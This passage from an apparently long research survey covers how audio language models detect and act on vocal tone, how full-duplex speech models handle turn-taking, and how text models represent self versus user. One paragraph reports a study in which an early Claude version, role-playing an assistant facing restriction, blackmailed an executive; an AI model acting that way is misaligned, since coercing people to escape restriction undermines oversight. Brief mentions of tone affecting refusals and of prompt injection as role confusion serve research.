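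A better test would be to switch off the neurons that recognize emotion while the model speaks and see whether its voice loses emotion. If recognizing and expressing emotion share neurons, a user's anger could make the model sound angrier, and suppressing those neurons could make it worse at detecting that the user is upset.

A model may also lose an emotional style without any intervention. In the *Style Amnesia* (2025) tests, users told speech models at the start of a conversation to speak in a certain style, such as sad or fast. The models followed these instructions less well in later turns.

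### When the tone contradicts the words

LISTEN includes clips in which words and tone agree, but in its three other conditions the words are useless, misleading or absent. In one, the speaker reads a neutral sentence such as "It's eleven o'clock" with varying emotion. Another uses sarcastic speech, and the last has only sounds such as laughter and sighs.

Five audio language models from 2025 identified 17 to 35% of the emotions correctly from recordings of the neutral sentences. Always choosing the most common emotion would have scored 17%. On sarcastic speech, the models scored 36 to 39%, no better than the 39% from that strategy. On laughter and sighs, they scored 16 to 23%, well below the 33% from always choosing the most common emotion.

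Adding the transcript to a recording of a neutral sentence can make a model worse at recognizing the speaker's emotion. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 34.0% to 19.8% when it received the transcript with the same recording. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 34.9% to 41.7%, so a neutral transcript doesn't override tone in every model. In VoxParadox, models' answers also usually matched the words rather than the voice.

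Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested whether newer systems act on tone during a conversation. They used four production systems: OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus and Omni Flash from Alibaba. GPT-5.5 wrote the caller's lines, and a speech synthesiser read them aloud. Each system played three parts:

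- An emergency dispatcher calls back a number that has just disconnected. The caller says everything is fine, either calmly or while crying.
- A bank officer checks a transfer of $8,400. The customer authorises it in a calm or a frightened voice.
- A recruiter looks for volunteers for a food drive. The person agrees, either sincerely or with obvious sarcasm.

Each of the four systems went through each version five times. They ended the call with the crying caller and signed up the sarcastic volunteer every time, and they approved the frightened customer's transfer in 19 of 20 runs. They made the same decisions when the caller sounded calm or sincere.

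Three of the four systems could detect the tone when asked. The researchers played each caller's opening line 20 times and asked whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus said yes every time for the emotional versions and never for the others. GPT Realtime 2 and Gemini also told the versions apart reliably. Qwen3.5 Omni Flash did not. It called the calm customer frightened and the sincere volunteer sarcastic in all 20 runs of each.

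Telling the systems to take tone into account helped in only one scenario. When told not to approve a transfer on the words alone if the customer sounded pressured, they escalated the frightened customer's transfer in 15 of 20 runs. With a similar instruction in the dispatcher scenario, they kept the line open in 1 of 20 runs, although they mentioned the caller's distress more often. A milder instruction to pay attention to the customer's voice made GPT Realtime 2 equally suspicious of the calm and frightened customers.

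This is good evidence that a system can detect a tone and still not act on it, but the test has only three scenarios, each with a single opening line. Running the same scenario five times doesn't test five different callers. The dispatcher's prompt also described the call as short and routine, and nobody tested what human dispatchers or bank officers would do under the same instructions. A bank that blocks a transfer whenever a customer sounds nervous would also cause problems for customers who are merely nervous.

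*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) describes a broader test with 189 sentences. A speech synthesiser speaks each one with two different emotions, and a model must choose between two replies. The right reply depends on the tone, so a model cannot work it out from a transcript alone.

Models also rely on the words when people ask them to judge the voice itself. Bartelds and colleagues report that Corrêa and colleagues found four models judged emotion mainly by the words, even when the prompt told them to consider only the tone. In Bartelds and colleagues' own tests, older adult voices read lines written for a small child, and GPT Realtime 2 estimated the speakers' ages at about five.

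### Following the tone through the layers

In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) traced speaking style through Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Chroma-4B, a model that can clone voices, and also examined Whisper's speech encoder. Their recordings came from Expresso, in which speakers say the same sentences in different styles. The study used seven styles: default, enunciated, confused, happy, sad, laughing and whispered.

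They trained a linear probe at each layer on three speakers and tested it on a fourth, so the probe could not succeed by recognising individual speakers. Then they asked each model to describe the tone in its own words and sorted the descriptions by keyword. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and random guessing would score 14.3%.

| Model | Probe, best encoder layer | Probe, last layer | Model's own description | Dependence on words |
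|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 82 | 79 | 20 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 85 | 74 | 54 | 0.27 |
| Chroma-4B | 85 | 60 | 23 | 0.84 |

The last column compares how well the sentence and the style each predict the model's description:

dependence on words = I(description, sentence) / [I(description, sentence) + I(description, style)]

Here I is normalised mutual information, which is 0 when two variables are independent and 1 when each determines the other. A ratio near 1 means the description depends almost entirely on the words. Chroma described the tone of "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven speaking styles, including whispering and laughing.

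Qwen2-Audio makes little use of the information about speaking style in its last layer. A probe could identify the style from that layer with 79% accuracy, but the model described only 1% of the whispered clips as whispered. Qwen2.5-Omni retained slightly less of this information in its last layer but used far more of it, recognising 94% of the whispers.

Part of the gap between probe and description comes from the test. The probe learned the seven labels from examples, while the models had to describe the emotion in their own words. Qwen2.5-Omni described a weather forecast read in a sad voice as "sleepy", which is a reasonable description of slow, quiet speech but counts as an error. The ratio also depends on how finely the researchers classify the sentences. When they sorted the sentences into seven groups to match the seven styles, Chroma's ratio fell from 0.84 to 0.32, so Chroma no longer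 appears to depend mainly on words.

It is also unclear where Chroma loses information about style. Probe accuracy fell to 57% at the start of the network that prepares its speech and then recovered to 80%, so the information must have survived somewhere. Koduru and colleagues did not probe the 36 language-model layers in between because alignment scores suggested that the styles had become indistinguishable there. But Whisper's alignment scores were also high, never falling below 0.92, and a probe still identified the style from its vectors with 83% accuracy.

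Peng and Nuchged measured the gap differently in Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-multimodal, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio. They used sentences spoken as questions or statements, and others that actors had read with different emotions. They applied the logit lens to the vector at the position where the model is about to answer, to check whether it favoured the right category, such as "question". Then they compared the model's answers when it was given the transcript alone, the recording, or the transcript with a written note about the tone.

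share recovered = (recording − transcript) / (transcript with note − transcript)

If a model recognises 20% of questions from the transcript, 80% with the note and 50% from the recording, it recovers half the possible gain.

The lens found the right category in eight of eleven combinations of model and recordings. In seven of those eight, the models' answers reflected only part of this information. The exception was Audio Flamingo 3, which recovered 92% of the gain on one set of acted emotions. In telling questions from statements, three models recovered 30 to 36% of the gain. DeSTA2.5-Audio recovered none and answered "statement" for every clip, although a probe could separate the two perfectly from its vectors.

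The written note is a demanding test, because a model could reasonably trust an explicit statement more than a tone of voice. The evidence is also weaker for intonation than for emotion. In the other three models, a probe recovered only 0.2 to 0.4 of the one bit needed to tell a question from a statement.

Changing the models' late vectors can change their answers. Peng and Nuchged replaced the vector at the answer position with one from a clip of the opposite emotion, and the answer scores moved in the expected direction in all sixteen tests on one collection. They also trained sparse autoencoders and found that changing 33 to 102 features was enough to push nearly all answers towards a chosen category in 17 of 18 cases. Some emotion features tracked variation in loudness. As in their steering experiments, the changes biased the answers but did not improve recognition.

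Both studies place the main problem in the language model, after the tone has passed through the encoder and the connecting network, except in Phi-4, which loses much of the emotion earlier. This account fits a failed repair by Koduru and colleagues, who retrained Qwen2-Audio's connecting network to emphasise style over words. The model's dependence on words stayed at 0.98. Before the retraining, a probe could already read style there with 79% accuracy, so the model probably wasn't held back by a lack of information at that point.

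The studies seem to disagree about Qwen2.5-Omni, probably because they used different recordings. Koduru and colleagues describe the model as driven by sound, while Peng and Nuchged found that it recovered only 48% of the possible gain on one set of acted emotions and 24% on another. The model did very well on whispering and laughing, which are easy to hear. But in Expresso it was right only 44% of the time on happy speech and 30% on sad speech, which is closer to what Peng and Nuchged found.

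A third set of probing results conflicts with both. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that probes could easily read age, gender and emotion from layers 0 to 6 of Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, but performed near chance on the later layers. These probes had only 100 clips per category, while Koduru's had roughly 1,500 per style. A probe with so few examples can miss information that it would find with more data, so this result is weak evidence that the information is gone from the later layers.

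However, models may actually lose information about fainter emotions. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) tested eight models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a mildly frustrated voice. The study used synthetic speech for 353 questions and tasks, and varied whether the wording and the voice were neutral or frustrated. When only the voice was frustrated, no model reported frustration in more than 3.1% of clips. Human listeners judged short excerpts correctly 65% of the time, so the frustration was audible but subtle. By contrast, seven of the models recognised strong acted anger in at least 73% of clips.

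Reluctance to call a subtle tone "frustrated" can't explain the result for two of the models. When given both versions of a clip and asked to pick the frustrated one, they chose correctly 50% and 53% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing.

The researchers could examine the internal vectors of only two models, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiMo-Audio. In the middle of the speech encoder, a probe picked the more frustrated of two clips 67% and 69% of the time, about as well as a probe on 18 simple acoustic measurements. By the last layer, at the position where the model answers, accuracy had fallen to 61% in Qwen2.5-Omni and 54% in MiMo-Audio, which is not clearly above chance. For the other six models, the evidence for the title's claim that they "hear" frustration is indirect. In some of them, a more agitated voice made a report of frustration more likely when the words also expressed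 frustration.

### Training a model to use tone

Chen and colleagues suspect that audio language models inherit their preference for words from the text models they start from. Koduru and colleagues think later training matters more. They argue that Qwen2.5-Omni uses style because it was also trained to produce speech, while Qwen2-Audio was trained only to produce text. But they compared finished models that also differ in other ways, and did not test the idea by training two versions of one model. Chroma also produces speech but described tone poorly, so training a model to produce speech is not enough in every design.

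Yang and colleagues tried to change the preference directly. They studied questions such as "Could you teach me how to fix my broken lamp?", which need a different answer when a child is asking. The models adjusted their interpretation when the speaker stated an age, but not when only the voice revealed it. When a spoken sentence such as "I'm six years old" or "I'm thirty years old" was added to a question, the vectors for child and adult speakers began to diverge at layer 7. When only the voice differed, the vectors became more alike from layer 7 to layer 14.

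The researchers treated layers 0 to 6 as rich in information about the speaker and layers 7 to 14 as where the model works out what a request means. They fine-tuned both groups and left the later layers unchanged. The training examples paired identical words with different speakers or emotions, so the model had to use the voice to give the right reply. An added classifier helped preserve information about the speaker.

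Yang and colleagues report that this made Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio more sensitive to age, gender and emotion, worked better than fine-tuning every layer, and reduced unsuitable answers to children. They measured this with their own scores, and the child-safety test consists of 70 questions in synthetic voices, so the benefit for real children is uncertain. Still, like the improvement on VoxParadox after fine-tuning, the result suggests that models can learn to use vocal information they previously ignored.

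Luo and colleagues warn that as models become more responsive to tone, a user's mood may start to affect the quality of their answers. In their test, the frustrated voice did not detectably change the accuracy of seven of the eight models, but this does not show that models that miss frustration would stay just as accurate if they detected it. Other researchers have already found that an emotional tone of voice can change whether a model refuses a harmful request.

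## How does a speech model keep track of whose turn it is?

Unlike a pipeline assistant, Moshi has no separate program that decides when the user has finished speaking. *RetroThinker* (2026) describes how, in each 80-millisecond step, one Transformer takes in the user's audio and the model's own audio and text, then predicts the next text token. A second Transformer then produces the audio tokens for the model's voice. While the model listens, its text tokens are mostly padding and its audio is silence.

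Moshi chooses between speech and silence about 12 times a second, and any information about whose turn it is has to be in its vectors. A mistake about whose turn it is is an error of role, not of voice or persona. The model might talk over the user, miss the start of a request, or continue the user's sentence as if it were its own.

### What makes a model start speaking

*Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (Peng, Nuchged and colleagues, 2026) tested which cues get a full-duplex model to speak. The researchers wrote 40 monologues of about 50 seconds each and varied a single utterance in each. The speaker might ask the model a direct question, make a false claim, announce something dangerous, or stop for 1.5 seconds. They cut all other gaps between words to at most 0.12 seconds so that ordinary pauses wouldn't invite a reply.

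PersonaPlex started speaking within four seconds after 10% of neutral sentences, 34% of direct questions and 83% of silences. The corresponding rates for Moshi were 7%, 15% and 12%. False claims had no clear effect on either model. The words "that's all from me", with no pause after them, raised PersonaPlex's rate only to 17% and left Moshi's at 7%. PersonaPlex therefore appears to rely much more on silence than on a statement that the turn is over.

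The team also checked whether the models came close to interrupting without doing it. At each step, they measured the probability that the next text token would be a word instead of padding. Averaged over two seconds, a direct question raised that probability by 13 percentage points in Moshi and 7 in PersonaPlex. A false claim lowered it slightly in both models.

Silence is an unreliable sign that a turn has ended because people pause in the middle of sentences. When Roy and colleagues tested models on such pauses, Moshi took the turn about 98% of the time and PersonaPlex 58 to 66%. Moshi's 98% seems to conflict with the 12% above, perhaps partly because Peng's team counted only new stretches of at least four words.

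### Two copies of Moshi in conversation

Riera, Brusco and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, studied Moshi's internals during whole conversations. They connected two copies of the model so that each received the other's audio tokens as its user stream. A recorded prompt established the scenario, in which one copy was an agent and the other was a customer asking for a medical appointment.

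The researchers replaced some of the tokens passing between the copies with random ones, at four noise levels including zero. They used either the standard model or a fine-tuned version on each side, which gave four pairings. They also made the padding token less likely, with three settings per side, so that the models spoke more. With 20 runs of each combination, this came to 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 20 = 2,880 conversations of 100 seconds each, or 80 hours in total.

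At every step, the team recorded the last layer of the main Transformer in both copies. They compared the two recordings using centred kernel alignment, first as recorded and then with one shifted in time. Without noise, alignment peaked at about 0.5 near zero lag, and at 0.8 in some conversations. It settled at about 0.25 when the recordings were shifted far apart. Riera and colleagues attribute this remaining alignment to the shared pace of the conversation, because it was below 0.1 under heavy noise.

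The team used the uncorrected formula on only 1,250 steps per conversation, which may have inflated the scores. But the score was low under heavy noise, so inflation can't explain most of the 0.5.

Riera and colleagues compare this alignment to brain scans in which a listener's activity follows the speaker's. Alignment is less impressive in Moshi than between two people, because the copies are versions of one network and receive the same two audio streams in swapped positions, which makes some alignment hard to avoid. Still, the effect of noise shows that the alignment depends on the exchange itself and not just on the similar weights.

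### Why alignment doesn't mean shared directions

The measure can't show that Moshi represents its partner's speech in the same way as its own, because it ignores rotations. For example, two copies of a model could take turns saying "ah" and "ee" under either of two designs. In the separate design, the first number holds the sound a copy is producing and the second holds the sound it is hearing. In the shared design, one number holds the sound regardless of which copy makes it.

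| Moment | Separate design: A | Separate design: B | Shared design: A | Shared design: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A says "ah" | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| A says "ee" | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| B says "ah" | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| B says "ee" | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |

In the separate design, YᵀX contains two entries of 2 and two zeros, so the numerator is 4 + 4 = 8. The denominator is √8 × √8, which is also 8, so the alignment is 1. The shared design also scores 1, even though it doesn't distinguish self from other at all and the separate design keeps them completely apart. To tell the designs apart, researchers would have to look within one copy, for example by training a probe on speech sounds while the copy talks and testing it while the copy listens.

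### Predicting the end of a turn

Riera's team also tested whether the recorded vectors contain advance information about turns. They trained some probes to predict the last moment before a silence of at least 80 milliseconds, and others to predict whether the same speaker would continue afterward or the partner would take over. The vectors came either from the copy that was speaking or from the copy that was listening.

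Each probe used only vectors from before the event, up to 1.92 seconds earlier. The researchers scored it by how often it ranked a real event above a non-event, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes did better than chance on both sides, and better without noise than with it. Fine-tuning made little difference.

Success on the speaker's side is unsurprising, because the model generates its next tokens from that same layer. The listener's side is more interesting, because the vectors there would have to reflect cues in the partner's speech.

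However, the scores stayed above chance even at the longest delays, where the probes had to predict the exact moment of a pause nearly two seconds ahead. That would be remarkable for a listener, but the probes may have simply learned when pauses usually occur. Every conversation began from the same prompt, and the probes were recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier steps. If the agent's greeting usually ends after about four seconds, such a probe can count the steps and predict a pause there without using any information about turns in the vectors.

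Riera and colleagues concede that their probes may have exploited such regularities and call their results optimistic. They also trained probes on shuffled labels to estimate chance performance, but shuffling destroys the timing pattern too, so this comparison can't rule out that the original probes relied on timing. A probe given only the elapsed time would have been a more useful comparison.

### Middle layers predict whoever is speaking

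Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, applied the logit lens to PersonaPlex. In one recording, a user asked the model to compare renewable energy sources "and explain their pros and cons". While the user spoke, the model was silent and its text output was mostly padding, but its middle layers gave likely next tokens for the user's speech: "pro" after "their", "and" after "pros", and "cons" after "and". When the model spoke, the same layers predicted its own words.

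The researchers turned this observation into two scores. For the vector h of a given layer at step t, the lens assigns a probability P to each possible token:

generation affinity = ½ [P(model's audio token at t) + P(model's text token at t)]

perception affinity = P(user's audio token at t + 1)

For audio, both affinities use only the first token, which represents content. Suppose a layer gives 6% to the model's next audio token, 2% to its next text token and 1% to the user's next audio token. The layer's generation affinity is then 4%, and its perception affinity is 1%.

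Chang and colleagues averaged these scores over 100 spoken questions, each followed by ten seconds of silence for the reply. Perception affinity in the middle layers was high during the question and fell quickly when it ended, while generation affinity rose. The user stream holds only silence after the question, and silence should be very easy to predict, so the fall in perception affinity suggests that the middle layers stop predicting the user.

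In the last layers, by contrast, generation affinity was always high, because the model has to produce tokens for silence even when it listens. Riera's team recorded only Moshi's last layer, so they may have missed the part of the network where the partner's speech is most prominent.

PersonaPlex builds on Moshi's training, which included predicting the user's next word, so its predicting that word is no sign that it has mistaken the user's role for its own.

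### A delay after interruptions

Chang and colleagues studied interruptions by first asking PersonaPlex something that needs a long answer, such as how antibiotics work. Five seconds into the answer, a user interrupted with one of the 100 questions. Perception affinity took seven or eight steps, or about 0.6 seconds, to reach its usual listening level. It reached that level almost immediately when the model wasn't already talking.

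Generation affinity was slower still. It took about 20 steps to fall after an interruption, compared with about five without one. The researchers call this delay "state inertia."

Perception affinity also depends on how predictable the user's words are, which could explain the lower score. A remark about a neighbour's puppy is more surprising midway through an explanation of antibiotics than at the start of a conversation. The researchers needed a behavioural test to find out whether the model actually misses words.

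The Zero-Buffer Benchmark puts the most important word first, as in "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?" If the model misses "submarine", it can't tell whether the statement is true. The benchmark has 50 subjects, each with one true and one false statement. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each answer was correct and whether it named the subject. The table gives both scores in per cent, with standard errors of 2 to 5 points.

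| Model | Measure | Not interrupted | Interrupted | Interrupted and steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | Correct | 49 | 28 | 45 |
| PersonaPlex | Names the subject | 74 | 40 | 72 |
| Moshi | Correct | 43 | 22 | 34 |
| Moshi | Names the subject | 67 | 29 | 64 |
| Raon-SpeechChat | Correct | 10 | 3 | 17 |
| Raon-SpeechChat | Names the subject | 29 | 16 | 24 |

Interruption lowered both scores in all three models. Correctness is the weaker measure, because a model that agreed with every statement would be right half the time. PersonaPlex scores no higher than that even without an interruption, and the paper's examples of failures include an answer agreeing that a bicycle has four wheels. Naming the subject is better evidence that the model registered the first word, although a good answer such as "No, it's yellow" would count as a failure.

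### The perception vector

The last column of the table comes from steering. Chang and colleagues went back to the ordinary conversations and picked out listening steps, which had high perception affinity and low generation affinity, and speaking steps, which had the reverse. For PersonaPlex, the thresholds were about 2% for perception and 3% for generation. The perception vector μ is the average vector of the listening steps minus the average vector of the speaking steps.

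When a user interrupts at step t₀, the researchers add this vector to one layer for three steps, with decreasing strength:

h ← h + α (1 − (t − t₀)/3) μ

For PersonaPlex and Moshi, the intervention used layer 23 and α = 5.5, so the strengths are 5.5, 3.7 and 1.8. It lasts about a quarter of a second in total and requires no training.

With steering, PersonaPlex and Moshi regained nearly all of their lost ability to name the subject. PersonaPlex also regained 17 of the 21 points it had lost in correctness. After steering, later steps gave more attention weight to the first moments of the interruption, nearly as much as when there was no interruption. This supports the idea that the models had been missing the opening words, and that the change of topic was not the only problem.

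The PersonaPlex result is probably too optimistic, though, because the scores of 45% and 72% come from the best of many combinations of layer, strength and duration that the researchers tried on the benchmark. They used the same settings for Moshi, so its improvement is better evidence that the method carries over, though only to a closely related model.

The result is also weak evidence about ordinary listening because μ was added at 5.5 times its original strength. Adding it once would be enough to move the average speaking vector to the average listening vector. The main comparison doesn't include a random vector of the same length, so part of the gain may come just from disrupting the answer in progress.

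Raon-SpeechChat's results are harder to interpret. With steering, correctness after an interruption rose to 17%, compared with 10% without an interruption. If steering only removed the delay, it could at most restore the uninterrupted score. However, the difference is only seven questions out of 100, which could be chance. The score for naming the subject stayed below its uninterrupted level even with steering.

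Raon's baseline may also be misleading. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, Raon spoke almost continuously and often started before the cue ended. So it may have been talking in the "uninterrupted" condition too, in which case the vector could recover more than the measured loss. Steering Raon without an interruption would have tested this, but Chang and colleagues compared only the three conditions in the table.

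The vector helps the model switch from speaking to listening, but software outside the model has to detect when an interruption begins. The researchers used a detector that responds to the energy of incoming sound, so a slammed door or a television could set it off. So could a user's "uh-huh", even though the model should keep talking after one. When the researchers added the vector at random wrong moments, answers got gradually worse as the false alarms became more frequent.

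Steering may have little practical benefit in ordinary conversation. On a broader benchmark of interruptions, it made no clear difference to any of the three models. People in that benchmark often begin with something like "Hold on", which gives the model time to switch before the important words arrive.

### When the user's words enter the model's sentence

A model that keeps talking through an interruption still receives the user's speech. In *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how the network's design affects what happens next. They built two full-duplex versions of the small text model Qwen3-1.7B and trained them with the same procedure.

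One version adds the user's vector u to the vectors for the model's own text and audio at every step, along with a learned correction:

y = u + m(text) + m(audio) + correction

The researchers place Moshi in the same broad group because it also combines the streams before they enter the language model. Their other version keeps the user's vectors in a separate memory, which the language model reads through extra attention layers.

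Combining the streams gave better answers. On one set of spoken questions, the combined version scored 50.7% and the separate version 38.3%. The combined version also responded properly to 72% of interruptions, compared with 32% for the separate version.

But when the combined version missed an interruption, its speech often became incoherent and seemed to blend the user's words with its own answer. The separate version usually finished its original answer coherently while talking over the user. The researchers read examples rather than counting errors, and they tested only one small model. Still, mixing the user's words into its own speech is a plausible way for a model to lose its role.

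### Following one speaker among several

The user stream can contain more than one voice, such as when a caller turns to talk to a child or a radio is playing. *JoyAI-Talker* (2026) describes two such cases from a standard benchmark. In both, the system is speaking and should carry on. According to *HiThink Turn* (2026), Moshi carried on in 19% of cases when the user spoke to someone else and 7% when there was speech in the background. Gemini Live did so in 99% and 30% of cases, and HiThink Turn, a separate turn-taking module, in 87% and 60%.

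*SpeakerTurn* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses a person's voice to track their turn. The system receives a one- to four-second reference recording of that speaker, together with the mixture of voices. It transcribes what the speaker said and assigns one of five labels: complete, incomplete, a short acknowledgement, a request to wait, or absent.

SpeakerTurn chose the right label in 83% of test cases, with an average F1 score of 0.811 across the five labels. The speech recogniser it was built from scored 0.197 before the extra training. The character error rate in transcribing the chosen speaker fell from 30.7% to 4.2%. Most of the remaining errors came from judging too early that a turn was finished, as the model did with 25 of 60 incomplete turns and 22 of 50 acknowledgements.

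Whenever a recording included the chosen speaker, it ended where that person's speech ended, so a system could often do well by following the last voice and ignoring the reference. A better test used ten pairs of cases in which the recording stayed the same and only the reference changed. The right answer was "interrupt" if the reference matched the person speaking and "ignore" if it didn't. SpeakerTurn got all ten pairs right, while a version trained without transcripts got eight.

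The test was small, with ten pairs of synthetic Chinese commands, and the researchers did not simulate echo from the device's own loudspeaker. Echo could matter a great deal for an assistant that has started to copy its user's voice, because a system that recognises the user by voice alone could mistake the assistant's echo for the user.

### Encoding each role separately

A model can also determine each speaker's role from the audio channel, regardless of how the voice sounds. *Omni-JEV* (Kong, 2026) uses the same speech encoder to process the user's audio and the assistant's audio separately. The resulting vectors enter the language model as two blocks, each with a written label for its role. The model then chooses one of five actions: listen, start a reply, continue speaking, stop, or resume an interrupted reply.

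Omni-JEV chose the expected action for 84.1% of audio clips. Always choosing "listen" would have scored 64%, and the best of the other systems tested on all the clips scored 51.5%. The other systems had no training on the task and received only the user's audio, so comparing them with Omni-JEV is uneven. Omni-JEV scored 98.6% on single command words, to which Kong had assigned actions by convention, but 78.4% on the largest set of conversations.

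Kong acknowledges that the experiments do not isolate the benefit of separate roles. The prompt can state in words whether the assistant is currently speaking, so the model may not need the assistant's audio to track this. In single-channel recordings, both blocks can contain the same mixture of voices when people talk over each other. Swapping the two role labels while keeping the audio the same would test whether the model uses the labels, as swapping the references did for SpeakerTurn.

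## Does a language model represent itself separately from its user?

Most of the direct evidence comes from text models. Researchers do not appear to have run the central experiments on a model that speaks, so applying the results to speech is an inference. That inference is reasonable to attempt because developers build audio language models around text models, and the audio models may inherit the text models' way of telling participants apart.

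A text model might represent which messages are its own (its role) and what character it presents (its persona). Researchers have found signs of both, but they found that the model used the same directions to represent emotion for itself and for its user.

### Whose emotion is it?

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a text model from their employer, Anthropic. They began with 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character felt that emotion. The researchers averaged Claude's internal vectors over each story from the 50th token onward, then subtracted the average across all the emotions:

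v(anger) = mean(anger stories) − mean(all emotions)

They also removed the directions that varied most in emotionally neutral text, since these were unlikely to be about emotion.

The resulting vectors affect what Claude does. In one test, an early version of Claude played an AI assistant that could avoid being restricted by blackmailing an executive. Adding the "desperate" vector made it blackmail him more often, and adding the "calm" vector made it do so less often. The researchers stress that this doesn't imply Claude feels anything.

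The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words. Their activity at the colon after "Assistant", just before Claude replies, correlated more strongly with the emotional tone of the reply (0.87) than their activity at the end of the user's message did (0.59). They can also differ from the user's stated mood. When a user wrote that they felt great after taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, the "terrified" vector became more active while Claude was still processing the message.

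To test whether Claude separates its own emotions from the user's, the researchers generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and chose each participant's emotion at random. An excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant, for example. They could then compute four vectors for every emotion:

| | On the human's turns | On the Assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
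| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

If Claude had a permanent direction for "the Assistant is angry", that direction should appear on everyone's turns, and the two vectors in the bottom row would match. If Claude instead represents the anger of whoever is speaking, the two "present speaker" vectors should match.

The second prediction was right. The vector for the Assistant's anger on its own turns was very similar to the vector for the human's anger on the human's turns. The two vectors for the other speaker's anger (the human's on the Assistant's turns and the Assistant's on the human's turns) were also similar to each other, but nearly perpendicular to the first pair. Renaming the participants "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave much the same vectors, so they are not tied to the Assistant.

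A high reading on the anger vector therefore means little unless one knows whose turn it is. For the same reason, Claude may not store a mood of its own from one turn to the next. If it seems calm for a whole conversation, the calm vector may reactivate at each step as attention retrieves earlier context.

The researchers looked for a lasting mood by training a probe on dialogues in which characters hid their emotion or talked about something else. The probe picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated the probe most had little discernible emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues. A lasting mood could still exist in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

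All of this evidence comes from one closed model and from model-written dialogues. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) recovered part of the arrangement of the 171 emotion vectors in Gemma-2-27B, including an axis from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. This supports the emotion vectors, but not the finding about present and other speakers.

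*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) provides better support for that finding, although it studied character traits rather than emotions. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight people, each with a trait such as patience or ambition, and trained a probe that could learn several ways of reading the same trait. The probe learned one set of directions for the person the text is currently describing and another, largely unrelated set for the person described before that.

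The same pattern appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing people. Another set of directions represented people the current speaker had mentioned earlier, whether that speaker was the user or the assistant. Bogdan and Lindsey found no set used only for the user or only for the assistant, even when the two described themselves. The only difference between the two was that people the user had described remained readable for longer.

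### A mark on the model's own messages

A model could still have a separate marker for itself that the emotion vectors would not show. Suppose the first number in a vector is 1 for angry and −1 for calm, and the second is 1 for the Assistant and −1 for the human. An angry Assistant is (1, 1) and a calm one is (−1, 1), which average to (0, 1). Subtracting that average from the angry vector gives an anger direction of (1, 0). The same calculation for the human also gives (1, 0), so the two anger directions match even though the second number always shows who is speaking.

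Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, looked for such a marker in 25 open models from 14 developers. They took neutral passages of about 50 to 65 tokens and presented each one as a message from the assistant, from the user, or from the system, which is where a developer's instructions normally go. Only the header and any formatting that comes with it differed. The researchers then measured the distances D between the three resulting vectors:

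R = D(user, system) / average of D(assistant, user) and D(assistant, system)

R is low when the assistant version is much farther from the user and system versions than they are from each other. For example, if the user and system versions are 1 unit apart and the assistant version is 4 units from each, R is 0.25. The researchers calculated the same ratio for the user and system versions, and counted a layer as carrying the mark if the assistant's ratio was the lowest for at least 80% of the test passages.

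In 13 of the 25 models, the assistant's message stood out in this way in at least one layer beyond the first third of the network.

The researchers also asked each model who had written the passage. Seven models answered "you" clearly more often for assistant messages than for the others, and all seven were among the thirteen with the mark. If the mark and the answers were unrelated, this would happen 0.4% of the time. That figure is probably too low because it treats the models as independent, but several of the seven are Qwen models or are built on them.

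Editing the vectors gives stronger evidence. At each layer, the researchers found the eight directions that best separated assistant messages from user messages. They then replaced an assistant message's values along these directions with those the same text had as a user message. In all six models they edited, the rate of answering "you" fell to 7% or less. The reverse edit made every model claim some user messages as its own, though in some cases the effect was small. Changing eight random directions had much less effect than the first edit.

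The same edits also changed behaviour in a guessing game in which the model is never asked who wrote what. In one message, the writer says they have picked a secret number. The model should say "Go ahead" if it wrote that message and guess if the user did. In the models that could play the game, the edits changed which role they took, always in the expected direction.

This is good evidence that some models use a marker for their own role, but it shows less than the word "self" in the title implies. The researchers supplied all the passages, so a model "recognises" a message by reading its label, not by remembering having written it. Qwen3.8-27B relied heavily on one piece of formatting, an empty reasoning section that its chat format adds to the assistant's earlier messages. When the researchers removed this section, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. The drop was much smaller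 when they let the model reason before answering, and hiding similar formatting in two other models caused only modest losses.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models often infer who produced a text from its style, even when the label indicates a different source. Li's team used neutral descriptions with no "I" or "you", so the style of their passages gave the model little evidence that conflicted with the label.

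### The Assistant Axis

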